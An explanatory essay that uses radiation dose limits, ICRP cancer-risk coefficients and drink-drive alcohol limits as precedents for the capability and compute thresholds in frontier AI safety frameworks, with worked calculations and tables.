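# Radiation dose limits and toxicological safe levels as precedents for AI capability thresholds

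## What is a surrogate threshold, and why use one?

A surrogate threshold is a limit on something measurable that stands in for a risk nobody can measure directly. Radiation protection rules limit the dose a worker may receive in a year, and toxicological safe levels limit how much of a pesticide or food additive a person may take in each day. Since 2023, several AI companies have published related limits for their own models. Under these limits, a developer must add safeguards or stop when its model becomes able to do certain dangerous things, such as giving real help to somebody building a biological weapon. In each case, people worry about a probability of harm, often years away. Inspectors have no instrument for measuring that probability, so they measure a dose, an intake or a test score instead. Radiation protection specialists and toxicologists have worked with such limits for decades,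 while AI developers and lawmakers have only begun to.

The drink-drive limit is a more familiar example. Police want to know how likely a driver is to crash, but no device measures that. A breathalyser instead measures the alcohol in the driver's breath, and the law sets a limit above which driving is an offence, even if that driver would have got home safely.

The number is useful because researchers know roughly how crash risk varies with a driver's alcohol level. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports a study conducted in Virginia Beach, Virginia, for the US road safety agency. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes around the clock and tested more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed. One week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same hour and tested two drivers who were going the same way and had not crashed. Comparing the two groups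 gives the crash risk at each alcohol level relative to a sober driver's, adjusted for age and gender.

Lawmakers have set limits at quite different points along that curve. In January 2026, the limit was 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in England and Wales and 50 in Scotland, according to the Department for Transport's consultation *Proposed changes to penalities for motoring offences* (2026). Singapore's limit was also 80. *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (Sun, 2026) describes a bill to cut it to 30, in line with Japan and South Korea. Parliament passed the lower limits in August, according to *New traffic laws for drink driving and road safety* (Tan and Sun, 2026).

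| Alcohol, mg per 100 ml of blood | Crash risk relative to a sober driver | Where this is the general limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.20 | Singapore, under the 2026 law |
| 50 | 2.07 | Scotland |
| 80 | 3.93 | England and Wales (January 2026) |
| 150 | 12.18 | |

### Two ways to set the limit

Write R* for the tolerable risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. Write x for the measurable quantity, and f for the link between the two, so that f(x) is the risk at level x. If somebody has estimated f, the limit follows by calculation: it is the value of x at which f(x) = R*. A legislature willing to put up with a doubling of crash risk would read about 50 mg off the table, and one willing to accept only a fifth more would read off 30. The sum also runs backwards. A limit of 80 mg implies that a nearly fourfold risk is tolerable, even if nobody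 in parliament ever put it that way. (Strictly, a tolerable risk should be a probability of some stated harm and not a ratio, since four times a tiny risk may still be tiny.)

Often nobody knows f. Regulators then usually find a level x₀ at which researchers have seen no harm and divide it by a margin m, so the limit is x₀/m. As an invented example, suppose that rats stay healthy on 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day, and that the regulator chooses a margin of 100. The limit for people is then 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day. The regulator expects f(0.1) to be small, and a bigger margin makes that more likely, but the procedure does not estimate the risk because none of its inputs is a probability.

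Radiation protection mainly calculates limits from an estimate of the cancer risk per unit of dose, but some of its limits exist to keep people below a dose that injures tissue. Toxicology mainly uses safety margins, called uncertainty factors. For some cancer-causing chemicals, however, regulators do calculate a risk per unit of dose.

When there is neither a usable f nor a level that anyone trusts as harmless, the limit may be zero. The Singapore bill also contained a new offence of drug driving, which applies to any quantity of a controlled drug in the blood, with or without signs of impairment. Until then, as Sun explains, prosecutors had to link the drug to the driver's incapacity, and different substances impair people in different ways and to different degrees. The Virginia Beach data show that f can be hard to find for drugs. Drivers with THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis,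 in their saliva had 1.25 times the odds of a crash. The figure fell to 1.05 after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, and to 1.00 after adjustment for alcohol as well. A legislature could not calculate a THC limit from these figures, though Compton and Berning warn against concluding that driving on drugs is safe.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a radioactive source, a drum of pesticide or a bottle of whisky. Exposure is how much of it reaches a person. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes the same definition of risk from technical standards. A powerful radioactive source behind thick lead is a large hazard but poses only a small risk, because little of its radiation reaches anyone.

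Doses and intakes both measure exposure, but in different units. One gray is one joule of radiation energy deposited per kilogram of tissue. The sievert adjusts this figure for the type of radiation. *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009) endorses a scheme for British use in which alpha particles count twenty times as much as X-rays that deposit the same energy. The effective dose, a single figure for the whole body, is also given in sieverts and is further weighted for the sensitivity of each organ. Toxicologists state an intake in milligrams of the substance per kilogram of body weight per day, so that one figure can apply to people of different sizes.

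An AI model's capability is closer to a hazard than to an exposure. Koessler and colleagues treat it as a key risk factor and an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how competent they are, how willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. If one model is available only to a few vetted laboratories and an equally capable one is free for anyone to download, both pass or both fail a capability limit, even though they pose different risks. A dose limit has less of this problem because a dose already measures what reached the person.

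### Harm with and without a threshold dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie radiation rules in most countries, sorts the health effects of radiation into two classes. Deterministic effects, which it also calls tissue reactions, appear only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises. ICRPaedia's *Effects of Exposure*, the commission's plain-language account, gives skin burns and damage to the lens of the eye as examples. The threshold exists because radiation has to kill or disable a critical number of cells in a tissue before an injury shows. The commission expects no such effects below 100 milligray.

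Stochastic effects are cancer and heritable disease. The dose changes the probability of these illnesses but not their severity, so a cancer that follows a small dose is as bad as one that follows a large dose. For purposes of protection, the ICRP assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk, and that below about 100 millisievert the extra risk is proportional to the dose. It puts the extra risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert. An extra 200 millisievert therefore adds about one percentage point, which in ICRPaedia's example raises a person's risk of dying of cancer from a worldwide average of about 25% to about 26%.

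A limit safely below the threshold for burns prevents them, so nobody has to decide how many burns are acceptable. For cancer, under the ICRP's assumption, any limit above zero allows some cases, so whoever sets the limit has to choose R*.

In practice, the classes are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. For practical purposes, the ICRP defines a threshold dose as the dose at which 1% of people show the effect, so some people are harmed even at the threshold. Thresholds also change as data improve. In 2009, Cooper and colleagues cited studies of Chernobyl clean-up workers and Japanese atomic-bomb survivors that did not fit the ICRP's judgement on the eye, and warned that cataracts might develop below the ICRP's threshold at the time, 1.5 gray. For heart and circulatory disease, the atomic-bomb data were compatible with either a threshold of around 0.5 sievert or no threshold.

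Alcohol raises the same puzzle. A review by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), cited by the Department for Transport, found strong evidence that any alcohol in the blood affects the ability to drive. Yet in Virginia Beach, drivers with the lowest blood alcohol levels crashed less often than sober ones, with relative risks of 0.54 at 10 mg and 0.85 at 20 mg. Such small amounts of alcohol are unlikely to improve driving. In the raw counts, the difference between drivers below 50 mg and sober drivers was small enough to be due to chance, and a study of 9,000 or 10,000 people is too small to establish the risk at very low levels.

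### Thresholds for AI models

Koessler and colleagues classify AI thresholds by what each one limits. A *risk threshold* limits the risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long used these. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". An AI risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than some number of percentage points.

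A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which additional safety measures become necessary. A *compute threshold* instead sets that point by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and puts heavier duties on their providers. In the notation above, a risk threshold is R*, while capability and compute are two candidates for x, so only the limits on capability and compute are surrogates.

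Compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is the least directly linked to harm. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that better algorithms can yield high-risk systems with less computation than people had thought necessary. A compute limit can also include large models whose abilities are benign. Koessler and colleagues agree with the Forum that compute should serve only as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

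Choosing between risk thresholds and capability thresholds is harder. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "more principled" because they refer directly to harm to society, so a company cannot meet one by monitoring the wrong capability. A risk threshold can also use one unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies that set capability thresholds without a common unit may tolerate far more risk from one danger than from another without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

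Capability is a practical surrogate for risk because evaluators can test for it by setting a model a task and scoring the result. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know who would misuse the model, how often and with what success, and AI has no equivalent of aviation's long record of failures. The Forum makes the same comparison. In February 2025 it found that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, but conceded that capability is an "indirect proxy for risk". Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds (the calculation route, with a very rough f), and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in their decisions.

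### How good is the link, and who chose the risk?

For any surrogate threshold, it matters how good the link to harm is and who chose the tolerable risk. Both matter even for the drink-drive limit, where the link between blood alcohol and crash risk is unusually well studied.

Even there, f depends on the statistical model. At 100 mg, Compton and Berning put the relative risk at 5.64, whereas the model from an earlier study gave 2.66. f also depends on which harm is measured. Two-thirds of the Virginia Beach crashes damaged only property. For the risk of dying in a crash, the NICE review found at least a sixfold increase between 50 and 80 mg, compared with the two- to fourfold increase for crashes of every kind.

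A sound f for drivers does not guarantee that a lower limit saves lives, because f relates alcohol to crashes and does not show whether a new limit changes how much people drink before driving. The Department for Transport cites estimates that lowering the limit would prevent between 25 and 100 deaths a year. But Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 mg in 2014 and saw no significant fall in casualties. *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, by the economists James and Francesconi, discusses why and stresses enforcement and measures aimed at particular groups of drivers.

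Tim Naimi, a physician at Boston University, told the journalist Linda Carroll that the American limit of 80 mg is "simply a political compromise". Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs defended 30 mg as a deterrent and as the practice of comparable countries, not as the point where risk becomes acceptable. It said in the same announcement that no number of drinks before driving is safe. An elected parliament did vote on Singapore's limit, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own capability thresholds. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that these thresholds seemed to be based on whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not on how likely that was. A threshold set that way implies an R*, but nobody has stated it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do so.

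## How is the cancer risk of a unit of radiation estimated?

Radiation protection has an estimate of f, the link between dose and cancer, based mostly on survivors of the 1945 atomic bombs. The ICRP's current derivation, in Publication 103 (2007), produces two *nominal risk coefficients*, which give the harm per sievert averaged over a population. They are 5.7% for people of all ages and 4.2% for adults of working age. Deriving them from the cancer registers of two Japanese cities takes several steps, and at most of these the ICRP had to choose between defensible alternatives.

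### The atomic-bomb survivors

The Life Span Study follows about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the National Research Council's *Atomic Bomb Survivor Studies* (2006), a large proportion of them were within 2.5 kilometres of the point beneath the explosion, and a sample of similar size were 3 to 10 kilometres away. Researchers estimate the dose each survivor received, which ranges from almost nothing to several gray, and compare cancer rates at different doses. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) describes the excess of cancer as roughly proportional to dose from about 50 to 100 milligray up to a few gray.

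The excess took years to appear. The study's first report, in 1962, found extra deaths from leukaemia but no other effect on death rates, and only the reports of 1964 and 1965 confirmed extra deaths from solid cancers (tumours, as opposed to cancers of the blood), according to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* (2025). Of 10,929 deaths from solid cancer between 1950 and 2003, analysts attributed 527 to radiation, or about one in twenty. The count appears in *A message to Fukushima*, a paper that disputes the usual reading of these data. The estimate comes from comparing rates, not examining tumours, so nobody can tell which 527 deaths radiation caused.

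For Publication 103, the ICRP worked mainly from new cancers diagnosed between 1958 and 1998 rather than from deaths. Registers of new cases include cancers that people survive, and their diagnoses are more accurate than those on death certificates. They omit bomb survivors who moved away, which adds some uncertainty. *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Grant, Brenner and colleagues, 2017) extended the count to 2009, but it came too late for the ICRP's coefficients. By the end of 2003, 58% of the 86,611 survivors with dose estimates had died, according to *Studies of the mortality of atomic bomb survivors, Report 14, 1950-2003*. Those who were children in 1945 still had many of their cancer-prone years ahead of them, so their lifetime risk is partly a projection.

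Few other groups exposed to large doses are as informative. Many studies of patients are small or have poor dose records. Radiotherapy also often delivers more than 5 gray, which can kill cells that might otherwise have become cancerous and so make radiation look less dangerous per unit of dose. The ICRP used such studies mostly as a check, though it used several directly in its breast and thyroid estimates.

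### Relative and absolute excess

Statisticians describe the survivors' extra cancers in two ways. Write r₀ for the yearly cancer rate without the radiation and D for the dose.

- *Excess relative risk* (ERR) multiplies the ordinary rate: r = r₀ × (1 + ERR × D).
- *Excess absolute risk* (EAR) adds to it: r = r₀ + EAR × D.

For a man who was 30 when the bomb fell and is now 70, the ICRP's model gives an ERR of 0.35 per gray for all solid cancers, meaning that one gray raises his yearly risk by 35%. For a woman, the ERR is 0.58. In absolute terms, one gray adds about 43 cases a year per 10,000 such men and 60 per 10,000 such women. Both the relative and absolute risk models depend on age. For instance, the ERR falls by 17% for each decade older a person was when exposed.

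The two models fit the Japanese data almost equally well, but they give different risk estimates when applied to countries with different cancer rates. Calculating a coefficient for the whole world requires applying them to such countries.

Stomach cancer is the extreme case, since at a given age it was about twelve times as common in Japan as in the United States. Suppose that some dose causes 12 extra stomach cancers in a group of Japanese people. The same dose would cause 12 in an equal group of Americans if radiation adds a fixed number of cases, but only one if it multiplies the ordinary rate. Which is right depends on why the countries differ. Multiplication makes sense if Japanese people are exposed to more of whatever makes damaged cells grow into tumours, and addition makes sense if they are exposed to more of the other things that do the initial damage. The ICRP had little evidence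 either way, so it took the average, which in this example is 6.5. It conceded that such an average does not really represent a range of answers that may all be equally likely.

For most organs, the gap between countries is much narrower, so the choice of model matters less. The ICRP gave the absolute and relative models equal weight except where it saw a reason not to. It used only the absolute model for breast cancer, because a combined analysis of several irradiated groups found strong evidence against a common relative risk. It used only the relative model for thyroid cancer, because the number of cases doctors find depends on how hard they look. For lung cancer, it gave the relative model a weight of 30%.

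The ICRP applied these mixtures to a hypothetical population, the simple average of an Asian composite (Shanghai, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki) and a Euro-American one (Sweden, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States). It then averaged over the two sexes and over age at exposure, from birth to 85 for the general coefficient and from 18 to 64 for the workers' coefficient. The workers' coefficient is lower largely because it excludes children, who are more sensitive to radiation. Averaging the measured cancer rates in this way is a convention.

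### From high doses to low ones

The survivors received their dose almost at once, and the estimates depend largely on people who received 200 millisievert or more. A radiation worker typically receives a few millisievert at a time, over years, so applying the estimates to workers requires two assumptions.

The ICRP assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose at low doses, which is known as the linear no-threshold model (LNT). Among atomic bomb survivors, the ICRP found this proportionality down to about 100 milligray. Below that, chance variation in ordinary cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The ICRP extends the line to zero partly because a single particle track can damage DNA in ways that cells often repair wrongly. However, it calls the model a prudent judgement for public policy and thinks unambiguous proof is unlikely to emerge.

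The other assumption is that the line is less steep at low doses, so the ICRP divides the solid-cancer risk by a *dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor* (DDREF) of 2. When it introduced the factor, the ICRP thought the most biologically plausible curve was αD + βD², where D is the dose, according to its paper *The Future of Radiological Protection*. If the true curve has that shape, the risk per gray is α + βD. If β equals α, the risk per gray is 2α at 1 gray but only about α near zero, so a straight line drawn from the high doses would overstate low-dose risk twofold. Spreading a dose over time may reduce the risk further, since cells have time to repair. The ICRP does not halve the leukaemia estimate, because its leukaemia model already contains the D² term.

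The ICRP's choice of exactly 2 was a judgement. Experiments on mutations generally gave factors of 2 to 4, and experiments on cancer and lifespan in animals gave 2 to 3. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council combined survivor and animal data, found values from 1.1 to 2.3, and chose 1.5. The ICRP saw no compelling reason to change its 1990 value of 2, which it called a "broad whole number judgement". If it had adopted 1.5, its estimates of solid-cancer risk would be a third higher.

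An ICRP task group has since reviewed the evidence again, splitting the factor into one part for the size of the dose and one for the rate of delivery. Rühm (2025), in *Major Conclusions*, reports that the survivors' risk of death from solid cancer per gray is about twice as high at 1 gray as at 0.01 gray. For each part, the group thinks values much above 3 or below 1 are unlikely. A value of 2 therefore looks reasonable, but 1 is also possible, and using a combined factor of 1 instead of 2 would double the estimated risk of solid cancer. The group did not examine whether protection rules should use a single combined factor.

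### From cancers to detriment

By this point the ICRP has a number of expected cancers per sievert for each organ. A skin cancer that a surgeon removes in an afternoon is not as bad as leukaemia in a young adult, so the ICRP converts cases into detriment, its severity-weighted measure of harm:

detriment = R × [k + q(1 − k)] × l

Here R is the number of cases per 10,000 people per sievert, and k is the fraction of those cases that are fatal. A fatal case counts as 1 and a non-fatal case as q, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the pain, illness and side effects of treatment that survivors go through. The factor l is the number of years of life lost in a death from this cancer, relative to the average over all cancers.

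For breast cancer, the ICRP estimates 112 cases per 10,000 people per sievert (R), of which 29% are fatal (k = 0.29). For most cancers, it counts a nonfatal case as a fraction q = 0.1 + 0.9k of a fatal one, which is about 0.36 here. The average case, fatal or not, then counts as roughly 0.55 of a fatal one, which reduces the 112 cases to 62. Because breast cancer kills relatively early, the ICRP multiplies this by 1.29 (l) to account for the years of life lost, giving a detriment of 80.

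| Tissue | Cases per 10,000 people per sievert | Fraction fatal | Relative years lost | Detriment | Share of total detriment | Tissue weighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Lung | 114 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 90.3 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| Breast | 112 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 79.8 | 0.139 | 0.12 |
| Bone marrow | 42 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 61.5 | 0.107 | 0.12 |
| Thyroid | 33 | 0.07 | 1.29 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.04 |
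| Gonads (heritable effects) | 20 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 25.4 | 0.044 | 0.08 |
| All tissues, including others | 1,715 | | | 574 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The total detriment, 574 per 10,000 people per sievert, is the 5.7% figure. In the same model, one sievert causes about 1,700 cancers and about 400 deaths per 10,000 people, and 1,000 of those cancers are skin cancers. Detriment gives almost no weight to the skin cancers and extra weight to early deaths, so the 5.7% is neither the probability of getting cancer nor the probability of dying from it.

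The fatality rates and years of life lost come from cancer statistics. No register records how bad it is to live with a cancer, so the value of q involves a subjective judgement, as the ICRP acknowledges. It adds that the result is usually not very sensitive to the 0.1. Counting years of life lost, which gives the same number of deaths more weight when the victims are young, is also a value judgement, though few people would object to it.

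### Why the figure fell after 1990

The previous coefficients, from Publication 60 (1990), were higher:

| Detriment, % per sievert | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population: cancer | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Whole population: heritable effects | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| **Whole population: total** | **7.3** | **5.7** |
| Adult workers: cancer | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Adult workers: heritable effects | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Adult workers: total** | **5.6** | **4.2** |

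For the whole population, about two-thirds of the fall comes from heritable effects, which nobody has directly observed in the children of irradiated people. The ICRP includes them because radiation clearly causes them in laboratory animals, and it estimates their size largely from mice. By 2007, it had learned that most mutations caused by radiation are large deletions, that few embryos carrying them are likely to survive to birth, and that common chronic diseases respond very little to a rise in the mutation rate. Two changes in method also lowered the figure. In 1990, the ICRP had treated every genetic disease as fatal and added up the damage over indefinitely many generations. In 2007, it set the fatal fraction at 80% and counted only two generations, because it thought the assumptions needed to estimate genetic change over hundreds of years were unsupported.

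The cancer figure changed less, mostly because the ICRP had switched from deaths to new cases and changed its severity weights, not because of new evidence that radiation was safer. When the ICRP reran the 2007 calculation with models fitted to deaths among the survivors, total detriment was 6.8% per sievert instead of 5.7%. The US committee's models gave 6.4% (still with a DDREF of 2), and the 1990 risk models, applied to the 2007 populations, gave 7.2%. Estimates for single organs varied more. The same 1990 models put detriment from colon cancer at almost four times the 2007 figure. The ICRP concluded that its overall estimate was reasonably robust and that the change since 1990 had no practical significance. It kept the round figure of 5% per sievert for fatal cancer, on which existing safety standards were based.

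All of these comparisons use the same data source, the same straight line down to zero dose and the same factor of 2. The spread from 5.7% to 7.2% therefore shows only how much the choice of model matters with those three fixed, and the full uncertainty is wider.

### Effective dose

A coefficient for the whole body is awkward to use when most real exposures are uneven. Inhaled radioactive dust irradiates mainly the lungs, and radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid. Effective dose deals with this by converting any pattern of organ doses into the even, whole-body dose that would carry the same detriment. The formula is

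E = Σ w_T × H_T

where H_T is the dose to organ T in sieverts, already adjusted for the type of radiation, and w_T is that organ's *tissue weighting factor*. The factors add up to 1.

Take an invented exposure to gamma rays that gives the lungs 10 millisievert, the thyroid 50 millisievert and the other organs nothing. Then

E = (0.12 × 10) + (0.04 × 50) = 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2 millisievert.

Multiplying 3.2 millisieverts by 5.7% per sievert gives a detriment of about 1.8 in 10,000. An inspector can add the 3.2 millisieverts to doses from other sources and compare the total with a single limit. This addition is valid only under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, because if risk were not proportional to dose, the effect of one more millisievert would depend on the dose already received.

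The weighting factors follow the shares of detriment in the table only loosely. The ICRP sorted the organs into four groups with round values and then adjusted some by hand. It gave the thyroid 0.04 instead of the calculated 0.022 because thyroid cancer mainly affects people irradiated as children. With the calculated shares, the dose in the example would be 2.7 millisieverts.

### A quantity for rules, not for patients

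The ICRP intends its coefficients for populations and advises against using them for individuals. In Publication 147, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (2021), Harrison and colleagues write for the ICRP that effective dose may serve as an "approximate indicator of possible risk". It does not replace a proper estimate, which would start from the dose to each organ and use risk figures for the person's age, sex and population.

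Their data show why. In a Euro-American population, a whole-body dose of one gray causes an estimated 18.5 cancers per 100 girls exposed before age ten, but 1.9 per 100 men exposed in their sixties. Estimates for single organs vary even more. For the hypothetical exposure above, their tables imply about 11 extra cancers per 10,000 girls under ten and about 1 per 10,000 men in their thirties, although both groups receive the same effective dose of 3.2 millisieverts. Most of the extra cancers in the girls would be thyroid cancers, which are rarely fatal. When one organ receives most of the dose, Harrison and colleagues recommend using the dose to that organ instead of the effective dose.

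The ICRP could have published separate coefficients for each sex and age group in 2007, since it had already calculated much of what it needed. It preferred one set because it wanted rules that treat all workers alike and all members of the public alike, an approach it defends in Publication 147 as pragmatic, equitable and workable. But a single figure does not show the higher risk to women and children. In their summary of the publication, Harrison and colleagues suggest calculating effective dose separately by sex and age in future, partly to answer the criticism that the present system does not protect those groups adequately.

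That option is now under review. ICRP's *Task Group 122* is reconsidering how to calculate detriment for cancer, including whether to give separate values by sex and age, how to apply Japanese risks to other populations, and whether to replace the severity weights with disability-adjusted life years, a standard public health measure that combines years lost to death with years lived in poor health. The group also questions why the ICRP presents the result as valid for the whole world when the risk models come mainly from Japan and the survival rates from the United States. Those survival rates are also out of date. Patients now survive many cancers more often, so the 2007 coefficients will tend to overstate the harm, as the ICRP predicted.

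*Radiation detriment calculation methodology* (Ban, Clero and colleagues, 2022), by an earlier task group, found that detriment changes substantially with sex, age at exposure, the DDREF, the fraction of cases that are fatal and the dose assumed in the lifetime-risk calculation. Other groups are working on heritable effects and on heart and circulatory disease, which detriment currently leaves out because the ICRP judged in 2007 that the low-dose evidence was too weak. In April 2026, the ICRP expected all three groups to send drafts to reviewers in 2027 (ICRP, 2026).

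## How does a risk estimate become a dose limit?

A regulator can use a coefficient of 4.2% per sievert to work out how much harm to expect from a dose, but not how much to allow. The ICRP recommended dose limits for more than forty years before it had such a coefficient. Since then it has changed how it justifies the limits, sometimes without changing the limits themselves. It first compared radiation work with other jobs, and later judged what a whole working life at the limit would do to a worker.

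### The tolerance dose

A large enough dose of X-rays reddens the skin. In the 1920s and 1930s, specialists set a *tolerance dose* at a small fraction of the dose that did this, assuming that a worker could tolerate that amount indefinitely. This was a safety margin of the x₀/m kind, except that it started from a dose known to injure people rather than one at which researchers had seen no harm.

The first international recommendations, in 1928, restricted working hours because no system for measuring doses existed yet. The ICRP now estimates that a worker who kept to those hours could have received about 1,000 millisieverts (mSv) a year. A limit on the measured dose followed in 1934. By 1951, the limit was about 3 mSv a week, or roughly 150 mSv a year.

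By 1954, two findings had weakened the case for a safe threshold. American radiologists were developing more cancer than expected, and the first signs of extra leukaemia had appeared among the atomic-bomb survivors. If cancer has no threshold dose, limiting exposure to a fraction of the skin-reddening dose reduces the risk but does not remove it. Nobody could prove or rule out a threshold, so the ICRP advised employers to make every effort to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". In 1956 it also cut the limit for workers to the equivalent of 50 mSv a year. It set a limit of 5 mSv a year for the public, who might now be exposed as military and civil nuclear energy grew.

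| Year | Workers, mSv per year | Public, mSv per year | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | about 1,000 (as working hours) | none | avoid visible injury |
| 1934 | about 450 | none | tolerance dose |
| 1951 | about 150 | none | tolerance dose |
| 1956 | 50 | 5 | caution about cancer and heritable harm |
| 1977 | 50 | 5 | comparison with accepted risks |
| 1990 | 20, averaged over five years | 1 | lifetime consequences; natural background |

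The early figures are modern conversions. The 1934 figure is calculated backwards from the ICRP's later account, in which the limit fell about threefold by 1950 and threefold again by 1958.

### As safe as a safe industry

The ICRP first put numbers on cancer risk in 1977 and used them to check a limit that was already more than 20 years old. *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), known as Publication 26, compared radiation work with occupations that had a good safety record, which it took to mean an average of no more than one work-related death per 10,000 workers a year. It held that fatal cancers from radiation should not exceed that rate.

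Dose records from large groups of workers showed an average of about 5 mSv a year, a tenth of the limit. The ICRP's *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting* (1978) left the 1977 risk factors unchanged, and a further statement in 1980 gave their total as 1.65% per sievert. Of this, 1.25% was for fatal cancer and 0.4% for severe heritable harm in the next two generations. The yearly risk was therefore:

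- at the average dose, 0.005 Sv × 1.65% per Sv = about 0.8 in 10,000;
- at the limit, 0.05 Sv × 1.65% per Sv = about 8 in 10,000.

The average worker's risk met the benchmark, but a worker at the dose limit faced about eight times the benchmark risk. The ICRP replied that every safe industry has some jobs that are more dangerous than its average, and that few people would receive the maximum dose every year. It also thought that comparing only deaths overstated the harm of radiation relative to other hazards at work, because an accidental death at work takes away about 30 years of life, compared with about 10 for a cancer that appears decades after exposure, and because ordinary industries cause many nonfatal injuries.

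This argument supports an average dose of 5 mSv, and that average depended on how far below the limit employers kept doses. If employers had planned work so that most employees received close to 50 mSv, they would have complied with the limit but exceeded the benchmark several times over. The ICRP recognized this and said it would accept such a pattern only if a careful cost-benefit analysis justified the extra risk.

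By 1990, the ICRP no longer found the comparison with industrial death rates satisfactory. In Publication 60, the *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), it objected that industrial safety varies between countries and over time, and that death rates describe whole industries whereas a dose limit applies to one person. It also saw little reason to think that society expects the same standard of safety from every industry. Meanwhile, new analyses of the bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk. At the 1990 figure of 4% per sievert for fatal cancer in workers, each year's average dose of 5 mSv would cause 2 deaths per 10,000 workers, twice the benchmark.

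### Four candidate doses

The ICRP's new method started from four possible limits on annual dose. For each one, the ICRP calculated the consequences for a person who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Annual dose | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose over 47 years, Sv | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Probability of dying from the radiation | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
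| Total detriment, with non-fatal cancer and heritable effects | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Years of life lost if that death occurs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Average loss of life expectancy at 18, years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The ICRP then looked for the dose whose consequences, taken together, were "just short of unacceptable". It judged 50 mSv a year probably too high. At that level, a worker would have more than an 8% chance of dying from the job and would lose over a year of life on average. The ICRP thought that many people would find this excessive, especially in newer occupations that ought to set an example. It decided to limit the total dose over a working life to about 1 sievert, which corresponds to 20 mSv a year.

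The ICRP's decision was a judgement, and it called its approach "inevitably subjective". Apart from the years lost per death, which stay at 13, the figures rise smoothly with dose, with no jump between 20 and 30 mSv that would separate a tolerable dose from an intolerable one. The ICRP gave reasons for rejecting 50 mSv but no separate argument against 30. Another committee could have accepted every number in the table and still chosen 15 or 30 because it disagreed about how much risk a worker should bear.

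The ICRP also published the probability of death for the old limit of 50 mSv a year under its 1977 risk estimates, which was 2.9%. This is similar to the 3.6% for the new limit of 20 mSv a year under the new estimates. The ICRP said it had not used the 1977 figures to choose the new limit. Even so, the cut looks more like a response to a higher risk estimate than a decision to tolerate less risk.

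The ICRP chose the form of the limit for practical reasons. A limit on lifetime dose would match the reasoning most closely, but an employer could let a young worker use up most of the allowance in a few years, and someone would then have to decide what to do with a worker who had none left. A strict annual limit avoids both problems but leaves no room for an unusually busy year. The ICRP compromised on 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

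### The arithmetic of the worker limit

The ICRP kept the 1990 limits in 2007. With the present coefficient, somebody who receives the full average dose every year accumulates

20 mSv × 47 years = 940 mSv = 0.94 Sv,

and the lifetime detriment is

0.94 Sv × 4.2% per Sv ≈ 3.9%.

The same calculation with the 1990 coefficient of 5.6% gives 5.3%, close to the 5% in the table. Both figures measure detriment, not the probability of death, and both assume exposure at the limit throughout a career, which the ICRP intended to be rare.

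If R* is the tolerable lifetime detriment, reversing the calculation gives an annual limit of R* ÷ (47 × 4.2% per Sv). An R* of 1% gives about 5 mSv a year, 5% gives about 25, and 10% gives about 51. Better data on the bomb survivors could change the 4.2%, but the ICRP could not derive R* from such data.

The ICRP also uses judgment in applying this formula. If it had kept R* at its 1990 value of 5%, the lower coefficient of 2007 would have allowed it to raise the limit to about 25 mSv. It left the limit unchanged, reasoning that the difference between the coefficients had no practical significance and that regulations benefit from stability.

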